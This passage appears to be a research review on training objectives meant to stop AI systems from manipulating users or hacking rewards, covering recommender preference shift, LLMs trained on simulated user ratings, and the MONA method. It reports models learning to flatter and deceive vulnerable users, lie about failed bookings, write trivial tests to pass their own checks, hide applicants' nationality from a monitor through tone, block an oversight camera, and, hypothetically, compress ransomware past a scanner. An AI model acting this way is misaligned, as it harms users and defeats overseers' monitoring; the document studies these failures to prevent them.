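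Context swapping caused less drift at first, because networks that kept changing environments learned slowly and therefore changed their users slowly. But the variety also acted as regularization by stopping the networks from fitting the quirks of one population too closely. Their accuracy improved, and they ended up causing more drift.

A recommender that chose articles at random also changed users' interests. The rules for updating interests make this unavoidable. If the user type with an interest of 0.84 in one topic saw 300 random articles, its interest in that topic would fall to about 0.75, because the user would also see articles on every other topic. An accurate recommender has a larger effect in the opposite direction. It keeps showing people their favorite topic, which strengthens their preference for it whether or not the recommender is rewarded for the change.

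Farquhar and colleagues therefore attribute the remaining drift to unstable user interests, which change even when the recommender has no incentive to change them. The objective removed that incentive, but recommending well still shifted users' interests as a side effect.

This explanation fits the results, but it would also fit almost any amount of remaining drift, since any drift can be attributed to instability. The gap between the ordinary and path-specific curves is the informative part, though indifference may not account for all of it. The networks still learned from the clicks of users whose interests had changed, while the ranking compared the networks on baseline interests. A network whose users had stayed close to the baseline would have learned something closer to what the ranking measured. Selection might therefore have favored networks that preserved their users' interests.

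Whether the remaining drift reflects an incentive also depends on how "incentive" is defined. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) assesses influence incentives using the environment's actual dynamics rather than what the agent is aware of during training. Its definition can therefore cover influence that an analysis of instrumental control incentives would treat as an accidental side effect.

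### Estimating and penalizing the shift

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues doubt that removing the incentive to shift users' preferences is enough, because even short-sighted recommenders can influence users in systematically undesirable ways. They propose estimating the shift a recommender would cause before it goes live and penalizing that shift during training.

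Farquhar and colleagues could read their users' interests directly from the simulator. A real platform has only a record of what it showed people and what they chose. Carroll and colleagues estimate preferences from such a record in three steps:

1. **Learn how preferences change.** A neural network reads a user's history and predicts their next preferences. An assumed model of how people choose turns these into a predicted click, and training compares the prediction with the real click.
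2. **Simulate a new recommender.** The new recommender picks a list of items, the network simulates a click, and both become part of the history. Repeating this many times gives a distribution over the user's future preferences.
3. **Go back to the start.** Existing users' preferences already reflect the old recommender. A second network therefore infers what each user preferred initially, and a third simulates how those preferences would have developed under a different recommender.

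The third step estimates a counterfactual, such as what a user would like now if they had seen random recommendations all along. Carroll and colleagues call the resulting change in preferences the "natural" shift and use it to approximate how preferences would change without a recommender. They treat this shift and no change at all as safe, and penalize other shifts. This can penalize harmless changes too, because nobody can list every safe one. Random recommendations are also not a neutral baseline in every model, since they changed users' interests in the other simulation.

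The penalty for a shift is the engagement a recommendation gets under the user's actual preferences minus what it would get under the safe ones. If $r$ is engagement under the actual preferences, $r_0$ under the initial ones and $r_{\text{rnd}}$ under the natural ones, then subtracting both penalties with weights $\nu_1$ and $\nu_2$ gives

$$r - \nu_1(r - r_0) - \nu_2(r - r_{\text{rnd}}) = (1-\nu_1-\nu_2)\,r + \nu_1 r_0 + \nu_2 r_{\text{rnd}}$$

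Carroll and colleagues gave the three terms equal weight, so a third of the objective still rewarded engagement under the shifted preferences. If the two penalty weights added up to 1, that term would vanish and the result would resemble a path-specific objective. One difference would remain, because the user would pick items according to their actual preferences while the objective scored those items according to the safe ones. The recommender could therefore gain by keeping the two close together. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that a system trained only to stay close to users' initial preferences would act to keep them static.

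Their experiments also used simulated users. Each user's preference was a direction on a circle, initially around 130°, and users became more predictable if their preferences moved toward 80° or 270°. The table shows total engagement under each set of preferences, averaged over 1,000 runs, for recommenders trained on the true user dynamics. The myopic recommenders maximized only their immediate objective, while the others planned ahead.

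| Recommender | Actual preferences | Initial preferences | Natural preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic, penalized | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-term, penalized | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The ordinary long-term recommender got the most engagement by moving users to preferences far from their original ones. Judged by those original preferences, its recommendations had slightly negative value. The myopic recommender had the same effect to a lesser degree. The penalty kept users' preferences much closer to the original ones. The penalized long-term recommender had the highest sum, as expected, since it was trained to maximize that sum.

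Engagement fell by about 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28, which is below what the ordinary myopic recommender achieved. Carroll and colleagues describe the loss as slight, but a company that earns money from engagement would probably notice it.

A platform doesn't know the true user dynamics, so Carroll and colleagues repeated the experiment using only networks trained on past behavior. They trained the networks on 7,500 simulated histories of ten steps each and validated them on another 2,500. Judged by the true preferences, the long-term recommender trained in this learned simulator scored 15.52 with the penalty and 3.36 without it. The learned model's estimates of these scores were 15.15 and 7.17. The estimates ranked the two recommenders correctly, but the manipulative one's estimate was more than twice its true score, so a designer who relied on it would have underestimated the problem.

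### Real users and newer simulators

A limited search found no test of a path-specific recommender on real users. The closest evidence is a large field experiment on a different kind of intervention. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) reports that a short-video platform ran a campaign of sleep reminders to reduce late-night use, but late-night engagement rose by 14.75% and overall use by 2.18%. The effects lasted for weeks after the experiment ended.

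Luo and colleagues attribute the increase to what the recommender learned. The campaign revealed a strong demand for the promoted content, which users' routine behavior would not have shown, and the algorithm updated its recommendations accordingly. A trial of a path-specific recommender would face a similar complication, because the first effect might not last once the system had retrained on the behavior that the new objective produced. Its designers would have to keep measuring users' preferences after the retraining.

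Real users may also be harder to shift than simulated ones. In Krueger and colleagues' simulation, people always become more interested in what they see and cannot resist. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, 2025) models users who know that content influences them and consume less of it in response. It shows mathematically that such users can prevent or limit unwanted changes in their opinions while still benefiting from the platform. If many people behave this way, preferences are more stable than Farquhar and colleagues' experiment suggests. However, the paper's experiments are numerical, so they don't establish how many people do.

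Newer simulators model users in more detail but have been used to test other remedies. In *Mitigating Problematic Social Media Use*, Livella, Bolis and colleagues (2026) use a model from computational neuroscience to simulate people who differ in impulsivity and preferences. They train a recommender with one module that maximizes engagement and another that discourages excessive sessions. Across 200 simulated runs for each type of user, the recommender reduced addiction-like behavior without lowering engagement. This approach requires designers to specify what counts as excessive, which is easier for session length than for political views.

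*World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) describes a learned simulator that could in principle supply the counterfactual clicks a path-specific score needs. To check that it responds to changes in preference, the researchers replaced 5-star ratings in users' histories with 1-star ratings and kept the recommended item the same. The predicted engagement changed to match the edited histories. They also used the simulator to simulate ten rounds of recommendations. The rating test shows that the simulator's predictions depend on past ratings, but not that real people's tastes would develop as it predicts. The researchers call it a useful proxy for reward, not an oracle for human behavior.

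## Has the approach worked on language models?

A chatbot that learns from its users' ratings is much like a recommender that learns from clicks. It can earn a good rating by helping the user, or by changing what the user believes, wants or does before the rating. Experiments with simulated users show that language models readily learn to exploit such ratings. Other experiments show that a change to the training rule can stop a model from gaming its reward when doing so takes several steps, but not when a single reply is enough.

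### What models learn from users' ratings

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model with safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users played by other language models. In each round, the model talked to these users, and the researchers trained it to favor its best-rated conversations over its worst-rated ones. They repeated this until the ratings leveled off. In all four settings they tested, the users sometimes rewarded bad behavior.

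| Setting | Exchanges | What earned a good rating | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy chat | 1 | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | To encourage the wish |
| Ticket booking | 2 | No mention that the booking had failed | To claim success, or to talk the user out of booking |
| Advice on trying something harmful | 2 | A pleasant experience after the user tried it | To leave out the risks |
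| Political questions | 1 | Agreement with the user | To agree with extreme views |

The harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds. The original model had behaved well almost everywhere except in some of the advice conversations, and new behavior could arise only through random variation in its replies.

The causal paths differ between settings. In the advice setting, the reply influences what the user does, such as trying smoking, and a user who enjoys smoking rates the rest of the conversation more highly. The recommender had the same kind of path, but through the user's tastes instead of their actions. In the therapy and political settings, the conversation ends after one exchange, so the rating depends only on what the user thinks of that reply.

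Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with a mixture of users, since real users are unlikely to all reward harmful replies. Only the "gameable" users gave such replies good ratings. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage their harmful wishes while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It told the two groups apart by their background descriptions, which portrayed gameable users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The result held when the descriptions did not mention gullibility.

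Such selective behavior is hard to catch with tests that average over many users. On standard benchmarks for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and toxicity, the manipulative models often scored about the same as the original model, and when 2% of users were gameable, there was no difference.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. They first mixed ordinary safety data into the training, up to 75% of the total. This did little to reduce the harm in therapy conversations, but it improved the benchmark scores, so the model looked safer than it was. They then had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in the booking setting the model went from lying about bookings to steering users away from making them, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to travel in such bad weather.

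The model's private reasoning was not a reliable warning either. In it, the model almost always justified harmful replies as good for the user, although it often also showed that it was willing to deceive them. The researchers caution that written reasoning may not reflect how a model actually reaches its answer.

These experiments show that exploitable ratings can overcome safety training, but not how often real people give such ratings, because the researchers designed the simulated users to be exploitable. Williams and colleagues cite a user study by Wen and colleagues, which found that training on human feedback can lead models to mislead real annotators about factual and coding questions. Williams and colleagues also expect manipulation to become more effective as training methods for long conversations improve. In their exploratory runs of up to ten steps, however, training was unstable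 and produced no more harm than the short conversations did.

### Safety training as a partial defense

In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) asked which models are most at risk. They adapted the therapy, advice and political settings so that half the users in each were gameable, and trained 11 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Each run used 600 training examples. A separate language model scored how harmfully the trained model exploited users, and the researchers measured how differently the trained model treated gameable users and the others.

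In the therapy setting, larger models exploited gameable users less, with a rank correlation of −0.84 between model size and the gap. In the other two settings, larger models exploited them more, with correlations of +0.81 for advice and +0.72 for politics.

The therapy and advice settings are otherwise similar, so Eshuijs and colleagues changed the advice setting step by step to find the cause. Telling the model it was a therapist alone removed the positive correlation. The results approached those of the therapy setting only after the researchers also stated each user's vulnerability openly and removed differences in writing style between the groups. They conclude that larger models respond better to explicit reasons for caution, but are also better at detecting and exploiting subtle signals, such as signs that a user wants validation.

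The protection in the therapy setting came from safety training. Two 7-billion-parameter models without safety training became about as exploitative as the smallest chat models, while chat models of the same size showed little or no exploitation. Eshuijs and colleagues suggest that training a model only on its own replies can't reinforce harmful behavior it never produces. But developers could not have identified the risky models in advance from their replies. Three models from the same family, with 4, 7 and 14 billion parameters, all started with a gap of zero, yet the 4-billion-parameter model later exploited gameable users more than smaller models did.

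Models could earn high reward in these settings without causing harm. Some gave fairly safe replies and still earned high ratings from gameable users, and asking the user questions raised the rating in both advice-giving settings. Safety training can therefore steer a model toward harmless ways of earning reward, but it does not remove the reward for harmful ones. The largest model had 14 billion parameters and all the users were simulated, so it is unclear whether the pattern extends to the largest commercial models or to real people.

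### How MONA changes the training rule

MONA ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval") changes what the model gains from its actions. Farquhar and colleagues presented it at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2025. It is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward through an unwanted strategy that needs at least two steps.

Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with its immediate reward and with all the rewards that follow:

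$$r(s_i, a_i) + \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j>i} \gamma^{\,j-i}\, r(s_j, a_j)\Big]$$

Here $s_i$ and $a_i$ are the state and action at step $i$, and $\gamma$ discounts later rewards. MONA replaces the sum with a judgment made at the time of the action:

$$r^I(s_i, a_i) + r^A(s_i, a_i)$$

The first term is the immediate reward. The second is the overseer's approval, an estimate of how much the action helps with the rest of the task. The overseer could be a person, a fixed rule or another AI system. In training, the algorithm splits each episode into single steps and updates the model on each step separately, so later rewards never reinforce earlier actions.

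Farquhar and colleagues use the graphical test to prove that MONA removes the incentive to control later states. In ordinary training, a directed path runs from each action through those states to every later reward. MONA excludes later rewards from the utility for the current action, so no directed path runs from the action through later states to that utility.

A path-specific objective keeps later rewards and replaces only the agent's influence on the delicate state with a baseline, whereas MONA leaves out every later reward, including those the agent would have earned honestly, and relies on approval to make up for the loss. But with MONA, the designer doesn't have to name a delicate state, choose a baseline or simulate what would have happened. Farquhar and colleagues regard the recommender that maximizes clicks predicted from a user's original opinions as a special case of MONA with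 no reward from the environment.

### Writing tests and then passing them

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning on two language-model tasks and one gridworld. To isolate the effect of myopia, they gave both methods the same rewards and changed only whether later rewards counted toward earlier actions.

In the first task, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a commercial model from Google, solved short programming problems in two steps. It first wrote ten tests for each problem. Another language model checked that each test was valid and correct, but not that the tests covered the problem well. Gemini then wrote a program and earned a reward based on the share of its own tests that the program passed.

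To illustrate how the incentives differ, suppose a varied set of tests and a trivial set each earn 0.1 for correctness, and the program passes 70% of the varied tests or 100% of the trivial ones.

| Tests written | Reward for the tests | Reward for the program | Credit under ordinary training | Credit under MONA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varied | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Trivial | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.1 |

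Ordinary training favors trivial tests by 0.3. MONA gives the model no reason to write trivial tests, but no reason to write varied ones either, because the approval doesn't measure variety. Whether the tests are good then depends on what the model already tends to write.

The results largely matched this reasoning. After about 500 training steps, the model with ordinary training typically wrote the same trivial test ten times. For a problem about sorting a list, it tested only a list that was already in order, and its program returned the list unchanged. The MONA model kept writing more varied tests and solved the problem correctly. It earned less training reward but did better on hidden tests of whether the programs worked. Both models tried the trivial strategy during training, but only ordinary training reinforced it. The pattern held across ten runs of each method.

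The setup was somewhat artificial. Gemini was already good at such problems, so Farquhar and colleagues told it that it was a bad programmer who should write incorrect solutions, which left room for training to improve it. They believe this subtly affected what the model explored.

### Hiding information in a loan summary

In the second task, Gemini first had to summarize a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, and a monitor penalized any reference to it. Gemini then accepted or rejected the application after reading only the summary. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the "correct" decision, while income minus expenses predicted it 70% of the time. A correct decision earned 1 and a wrong one lost 1, so the best average without using nationality was $0.7 - 0.3 = 0.4$.

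The model with ordinary training scored above 0.4 while almost never triggering the monitor. It had learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary. One applicant was a teacher whose income barely exceeded her expenses. When the application described her as Welsh, which meant the model should accept it, the model wrote that her debt-to-income ratio was very low. When the researchers changed only her nationality to English, the model wrote that she had very little disposable income.

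The researchers used the same kind of change as a causal test, altering the nationality in each application while keeping everything else, including the correct decision, fixed. The ordinarily trained model's score fell sharply, which showed that its decisions depended on nationality. The MONA model's score stayed close to 0.4. Each result came from five runs.

In one experiment, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally reversed the sign of the penalty, rewarding the model for mentioning nationality. The model still hid it, so the monitor did not cause the hidden code. They think the model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality before this training began, so it learned to communicate the information indirectly. A developer who used ordinary training and relied on a similar monitor would have seen almost no violations.

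### Blocking the camera

The third environment, Camera Dropbox, tests longer plans in a four-by-four grid. An agent earns 1 for each box it pushes into a hole, minus 0.01 per step. The designers want only one box in the hole, so a camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. The agent can earn more by blocking the camera with one box and then pushing both boxes into the hole.

Approval came from a policy that already performed the task as intended. An agent that considered only one step at a time pushed in a single box, while agents with longer planning horizons learned to block the camera. When the researchers added noise to the approval, the one-step agent became less reliable, but agents with somewhat longer horizons still behaved well and didn't block the camera. Designers could allow a longer horizon if blocking the camera took more boxes. In a real task, they wouldn't know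 how many steps the shortest hack takes, so they would have to choose the horizon cautiously.

In the gridworld, MONA kept agents from discovering a hack and also removed one that an agent already used. Farquhar and colleagues started one neural network with a policy that always blocked the camera. After MONA training, the network stopped blocking the camera and pushed in one box.

In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) examined the neural network results that the MONA team had released. Ordinary training ended with camera blocking in 91.5% of episodes and the intended behavior in 7.7%. With MONA, blocking ended at 0.0% and the intended behavior at 99.9%. Heath did not repeat the full training, so these figures are not an independent replication.

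### When outcomes return through the approval

MONA's protection depends on how the overseer decides what to approve. If the overseer waits to see what an action leads to, the action can again be rewarded for its effects on later states. Farquhar and colleagues showed this in the loan task. They gave the summary to a frozen copy of a model, let that copy make the decision, and used the reward for the decision as approval for the summary. This resembles decoupled approval because the model in training doesn't control the later step. But the model in training still learned to write summaries whose tone influenced the frozen copy, and the decisions again depended on nationality.

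Farquhar and colleagues describe a range of ways to form an approval, here in rough order from safest to least safe:

| Source of approval | How a hack could earn approval |
|---|---|
| The overseer predicts how they would finish the task themselves | Only if the overseer mistakes it for a useful step in their own plan |
| The overseer predicts how useful the action will be to the agent | Only if the overseer mistakes it for a useful step |
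| A stronger predictor, such as a prediction market, forecasts the reward | The predictor foresees that the hack will pay |
| The overseer finishes the task, and the result becomes the approval | The action nudges the overseer into completing the hack |
| The agent finishes the task in a simulator | The hack works in the simulator |
| The agent finishes the task in the real environment | As under ordinary training |

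They expect the second option to be right in many cases, because people can often judge a plan they could not have carried out. A better forecast can make the agent less safe. For example, traders in a prediction market might notice the nationality hidden in a loan summary and correctly forecast a high reward. The overseer would then approve of the summary without knowing why it would succeed.

A practical system would probably need to learn its approval from data. Heath tried this in Camera Dropbox. He trained simple classifiers to predict whether an action would lead to the intended behavior or to a hack, and used the difference between the two predictions as the approval. His best agent never blocked the camera, but it did the task as intended in only 11.9% of episodes.

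This result is weak evidence about whether learned approval is safe. Heath points out that an agent that can't do the task may also be unable to hack it. He trained his agents for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and ran most configurations only once. With longer training, the agents might have learned to do the task or to block the camera.

### What MONA costs

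A MONA agent will usually earn less of the measured reward than an agent with ordinary training, since it doesn't optimize the total. In the two language-model tasks, the lower reward was no real loss, because the ordinary agent's extra reward came from trivial tests or from using nationality. In a task with an accurate reward, a MONA agent would give up good strategies that the overseer fails to recognize.

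Farquhar and colleagues prove that the loss can be limited. Suppose that the approval for an action equals the expected future reward if an expert policy $\pi$ took over afterwards. MONA then picks the action

$$\arg\max_a \big(r^I(s,a) + \mathbb{E}[V_\pi(s')]\big) = \arg\max_a Q_\pi(s,a)$$

where $V_\pi(s')$ is the expert's expected total reward from the next state and $Q_\pi$ is the total for taking action $a$ and then following the expert. Choosing the best such action in every state never does worse than the expert, by a standard result in reinforcement learning. A MONA agent can therefore outperform the expert whose judgment it learns from. If the expert is optimal, so is the agent.

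However, "optimal" here means optimal for the reward as the designers wrote it. If that reward has a loophole, the optimal policy exploits it, and approval based on that policy trains the agent to do the same. In Camera Dropbox, the researchers avoided this by basing approval on a policy for a corrected reward. MONA can match ordinary training completely only if its approval signal also rewards any hacks that score well under the written reward.

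Designers can trade safety for performance by letting the agent optimize over a few steps instead of one. This usually makes the agent more capable and reward hacking more likely, but not always. Farquhar and colleagues construct a problem in which a one-step agent earns 91 and a two-step agent earns −91, because the short-sighted choice is better in the long run. A one-step agent could also set up a hack by accident, because the setup looked useful for other reasons, although they consider this much less dangerous than an agent that searches for hacks.

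In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised developers not to use MONA on the systems of the time and to improve monitoring first. They expected monitoring to become less reliable as models improved. For example, an agent trained to make money might discover that it can send ransomware, which a scanner for malicious code would catch. If developers then used the scanner's warnings as a penalty in ordinary training, the agent might learn to compress the code so that the scanner missed it. A MONA agent would have no reason to learn this, because compressing the code would not look more useful to the overseer. They therefore saw a use for MONA where even rare hidden failures are unacceptable and the monitor might miss some.

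### From test tasks to deployed systems

MONA would not solve most of the problems that Williams and colleagues found. Their therapy and political conversations lasted only one exchange, so the training was already myopic and the user's rating already served as approval. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA can't prevent this kind of sycophancy. They recommend making each step no larger than overseers can judge accurately and combining MONA with better methods of judging single steps. In the booking task, a lie could also earn a good rating immediately. Even in the programming task, a model could cheat in one step by writing a program that recognizes the tests and returns the expected answers.

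The advice setting is the best match because its later ratings depend on what the user did after the first reply. MONA would give the first reply no credit for those ratings. A path-specific objective could instead score the later conversation as though the user had not tried the harmful activity, and the simulated user could supply that rating. Williams and colleagues did not test either method. They doubt that existing proposals, including path-specific objectives, can prevent harmful influence without unrealistic assumptions.

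Deception raises the same difficulty when the reward for a reply depends on changing what someone believes. In Sahbane and colleagues' number-reporting game, cutting the path through those beliefs left the agent with nothing to learn. *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (2023), by Ward and colleagues, applies causal analysis to deception in both language models and reinforcement learning agents.

The researchers tested MONA on a model that Google offered to customers, so the method can run on a commercial language model. But each language task had only two steps, and the researchers knew in advance where the hack was. They tested longer plans only in the gridworld. They also built an auction game in which two language models could have colluded over many rounds to keep prices low. The models tried several forms of collusion but never settled on one, even with ordinary training, so the researchers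 could not tell from the game whether MONA prevents it.

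## What does such an agent still optimize?

Taking one path out of the objective leaves the agent free to exploit the others. In the mobile game from *Counterfactual control incentives*, a 2021 post by Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman, the AI that picks opponents earns reward when players buy items. Suppose a path-specific objective stops the AI from gaining by changing what players think of the items. In a comment on the post, Koen Holtman points out that the AI could still affect purchases by matching a player with someone who is sure to win and will steal everything the player owns, so that the player has to buy replacements. This path doesn't run through anyone's opinion of the items, so the objective still counts it.

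A designer could also declare the player's possessions delicate, and then do the same for whatever the AI exploits next. Holtman notes that each addition makes the AI less able to raise purchases, and that picking opponents at random would be simpler.

### Pleasing a hypothetical user

Carey redesigns the recommender to maximize "hypothetical clicks", the clicks a user would give after seeing posts that leave their opinions unchanged. The recommender's instrumental control incentive then moves from the user's real opinions to the hypothetical clicks, so it still shows people things they want to see. But the hypothetical user is only a model, and the recommender gains from any mistake in the model that makes a post look more appealing than it is. If the model overrates celebrity gossip, for example, the recommender will show too much of it, even if real users ignore it.

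Some mistakes restore the incentive that the designer wanted to remove. Carey and colleagues warn that the click predictions must not include the effect of changed opinions. Suppose the designer of the two-post recommender fits a predictor to records of past sessions that don't include mood. Users who saw an inflaming post first became angry and averaged 0.9 later clicks, so the predictor predicts 0.9 later clicks after any inflaming post. With 0.4 immediate clicks, that post again scores 1.3, against 1.1 for the calm one. The designer's diagram contains no path through mood to the reward, but the prediction for an inflaming post still includes the effect of the anger that the post causes.

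Carey and colleagues suggest using a predictor that treats posts as independent, or training it on users who each saw only one post. Holtman replies that the independence assumption is false in practice. He thinks training on one post per user would work, but would leave so little usable data that recommendations might become much worse. Real platforms also estimate opinions by grouping many users with similar clicks, which makes it hard to separate what a person thought before a post from what they thought after it.

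Even with a perfect model of the user, the agent would exploit any errors in the sanctioned part of the reward. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that a sufficiently capable agent tends to cause a catastrophe when it maximizes a fixed reward for outcomes. In their example, a coding agent maintains the software for an electricity grid and earns reward for reducing outages and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns triggered when a sensor reading crosses a threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds and rewrites the simulator so that the tests still pass. If the designer had declared the simulator delicate, the objective would have scored the code on the original tests, which might have caught the loosened thresholds. The agent would then have looked for dangerous ways to reduce outages that the original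 tests don't cover.

Their main theorem gives a minimum for how much a reward must convey about what its designer wants. In the simplest version, each possible outcome is safe with probability $q$ and within the agent's reach with probability $p$, independently of the others. If the outcome that the agent picks is to be safe with probability at least $v$, where $v > q$, the reward must carry at least this many bits of information:

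$$\frac{1}{p}\left[v\log_2\frac{v}{q} + (1-v)\log_2\frac{1-v}{1-q}\right]$$

The factor $1/p$ appears because the designer doesn't know in advance which outcomes will be reachable, so the reward has to single out a safe one in many different situations. With $v = 0.5$, $q = 0.01$ and $p$ equal to one in a million, the minimum is about 2.3 million bits (0.3 megabytes), which is easy to supply. Marklund and colleagues consider far rarer safe outcomes, and suggest that specifying one for the coding agent might take terabytes and that the designer might need to specify millions or billions of them.

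The result depends on how rare safe outcomes are, and on how much an agent can infer about one outcome from similar ones. It doesn't carry over directly to path-specific objectives, because it covers rewards for real outcomes, while a path-specific objective scores an outcome in an altered model. Still, declaring a few variables delicate gives the agent little information about which of the remaining outcomes people want. Marklund and colleagues also prove that an agent with a poor reward can be useful if its capabilities are limited enough, for example by keeping its behavior close to that of a harmless starting policy.

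### Changing a variable without gaining from it

An agent with the right reward on its sanctioned paths can still change the delicate state. Carey's impact incentive covers such changes. Formally, let $W$ be the variable, $\pi'$ a baseline policy, $\delta$ a measure of distance and $c$ a positive threshold. The incentive is present if every optimal policy $\pi$ satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\delta\big(W_{\pi}(\varepsilon),\, W_{\pi'}(\varepsilon)\big)\big] > c$$

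A diagram with one decision admits an impact incentive on $W$ if and only if $W$ and some utility variable are both downstream of the decision. If the decision can't affect $W$, no policy changes it. If the decision can't affect any utility variable, every policy is optimal, including the baseline, which has no impact relative to itself. If the decision can affect both, we can build a model in which the decision is 0 or 1 and both variables equal it. The optimal policy then chooses 1, which gives a different $W$ from a baseline that always chooses 0.

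An instrumental control incentive also requires a path that runs through $W$ to the utility. In Carey's redesigned recommender, no path leads from the user's real opinions to the hypothetical clicks, so that incentive is gone. But the posts still affect both the real opinions and the hypothetical clicks, so an impact incentive remains possible. The graph with cut arrows in Farquhar and colleagues' proof doesn't show this, because it represents what the agent gets credit for and omits the real effect of posts on opinions.

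The variant of the two-post example in which the inflaming post earns 0.7 immediate clicks has such an incentive:

| First post | Clicks now | Later clicks at the baseline mood | Path-specific total | Actual mood | Actual total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.1 | Calm | 1.1 |
| Inflaming | 0.7 | 0.5 | 1.2 | Angry | 1.6 |

The path-specific agent picks the inflaming post, even though its score would still be 1.2 if the user's mood were reset to calm. If the distance between calm and angry is 1 and the baseline policy shows the calm post, the agent has an impact incentive on mood for any threshold below 1.

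An ordinary click maximizer makes the same choice here. It shows the inflaming post whenever that post earns more than 0.2 immediate clicks, while the path-specific agent shows it only above 0.6. The path-specific objective therefore changes what the user sees only when the post earns between 0.2 and 0.6 immediate clicks.

Holtman gives a similar example with a chain of five suggested posts, where a user who doesn't click leaves the site. The user has a 50% chance of clicking each cat post. The first panda post has only a 40% chance, but anyone who clicks it comes to like pandas enough to click every later panda post. Five panda posts therefore earn 2 clicks on average, and five cat posts earn about 0.97. An agent that ignores the change in opinion scores the pandas at 0.66 and shows cats. If the first panda post had a 60% chance, the same agent would score the pandas at 1.38 and show them,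 which would still change the user's opinion. Holtman prefers to say that such designs "suppress" an incentive rather than remove it. He adds that if every available post changes opinions, no rule for choosing among them can prevent the change.

### Two tests of intent

The click maximizer and the path-specific agent may show the same post for different reasons. Carey gives two formal tests of whether an agent intends to influence $W$ by choosing a policy $\pi^*$ over a worse policy $\pi'$.

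Additive intent, which matches Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, is present if the worse policy would do at least as well as the chosen one once it was given the chosen policy's effect on $W$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[\,U_{W_{\pi^*}}] \ge \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\,U\,]$$

Subtractive intent, which Carey introduces, is present if the chosen policy would do no better than the worse one once it lost its own effect on $W$:

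$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\,U_{W_{\pi'}}] \le \mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[\,U\,]$$

If no single variable passes a test, the test applies to sets of variables, and the agent intends to influence every variable in a smallest set that passes.

With the original figures for the two posts, a click maximizer gets 1.3 from the inflaming post and 1.1 from the calm one. If the user were angry anyway, the calm post would get 1.5, more than the inflaming post's 1.3. If the inflaming post left the user calm, it would get 0.9, less than the calm post's 1.1. The click maximizer therefore intends the anger by both tests. The path-specific agent's score doesn't depend on the user's actual mood, so no smallest set includes it.

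The tests can disagree about other agents. Suppose a gripping post keeps a user on the site and also makes them angry. A user who stays gives 1 click if angry and 0.5 if calm. A dull post makes the user leave, which earns nothing. The dull post would earn 1 click only if the user stayed and was angry, so the anger is additively intended. The gripping post would earn nothing if the user left, whether or not they were angry, so the anger is not subtractively intended. Yet half of the clicks come from the anger, and the agent has an instrumental control incentive on it. An audit that used only the subtractive test would miss that incentive.

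Carey proves that both kinds of intent have the same graphical criterion as the instrumental control incentive. A path-specific objective that cuts every path through a variable therefore rules out all three.

### When a delicate variable predicts reward

Armstrong and Gorman argue that an agent can systematically influence a delicate variable even when the causal diagram rules out an incentive to do so. Their example is a game that uses a tactic from a patent filing, where the system matches a new player with a stronger one who carries an expensive weapon. The new player loses, concludes that the weapon made the difference and buys one. To keep the AI from gaining by this, the designer has it predict purchases from the player's original ranking of the weapons.

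This works if the expensive weapon is a flashy sword that is no better than a cheap one. The player learns the same thing from either opponent, that swords are useful. With the original ranking, the player considers the two swords equal and buys the cheap one, so the AI gains nothing by promoting the flashy one.

It can fail if the expensive weapon is a mace. Watching an opponent use a mace also teaches the player how to fight with one. The AI has to predict what a player would buy if they had learned about maces but still considered the two weapons equal, and it never meets such a player. In its data, players who learned about maces always ranked the mace higher too, so it can't tell whether the knowledge or the ranking made them buy. Suppose a sword costs 5 and a mace costs 20:

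| Opponent's weapon | Player learns about | Actual purchase | Prediction if the ranking drives purchases | Prediction if the knowledge drives purchases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sword | Swords | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Mace | Maces | 20 | 5 | 20 |

Both models predict every real purchase correctly before the designer substitutes the original ranking. If the AI has learned the second model, the substitution makes no difference, and the AI keeps promoting the mace. With a lot of data, the AI might find a few unusual players who learned about maces without changing their ranking. Armstrong and Gorman imagine an artist who doesn't care how powerful the weapons are and buys the mace because it looks good. The AI would then choose every player's opponents based on that one artist's purchase.

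They suggest building the counterfactual around a random future event instead, because such an event carries no information about anything the AI does now. That isn't possible for a player's opinion of a weapon, because the match influences that opinion. Holtman proposes treating the player's knowledge as delicate too, which would deal with this proxy but not with others the designer hadn't thought of. Carey and colleagues had already warned that having no incentive on one variable means little in practice if another variable can act as its proxy.

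In the comments on the post, a researcher who helped develop the incentive concept agreed that a variable without a control incentive may still change as a side effect. They had added the word "instrumental" to the name to make this clear. Armstrong replied that the danger was greater, because the agent can learn to behave as if it were deliberately manipulating the variable.

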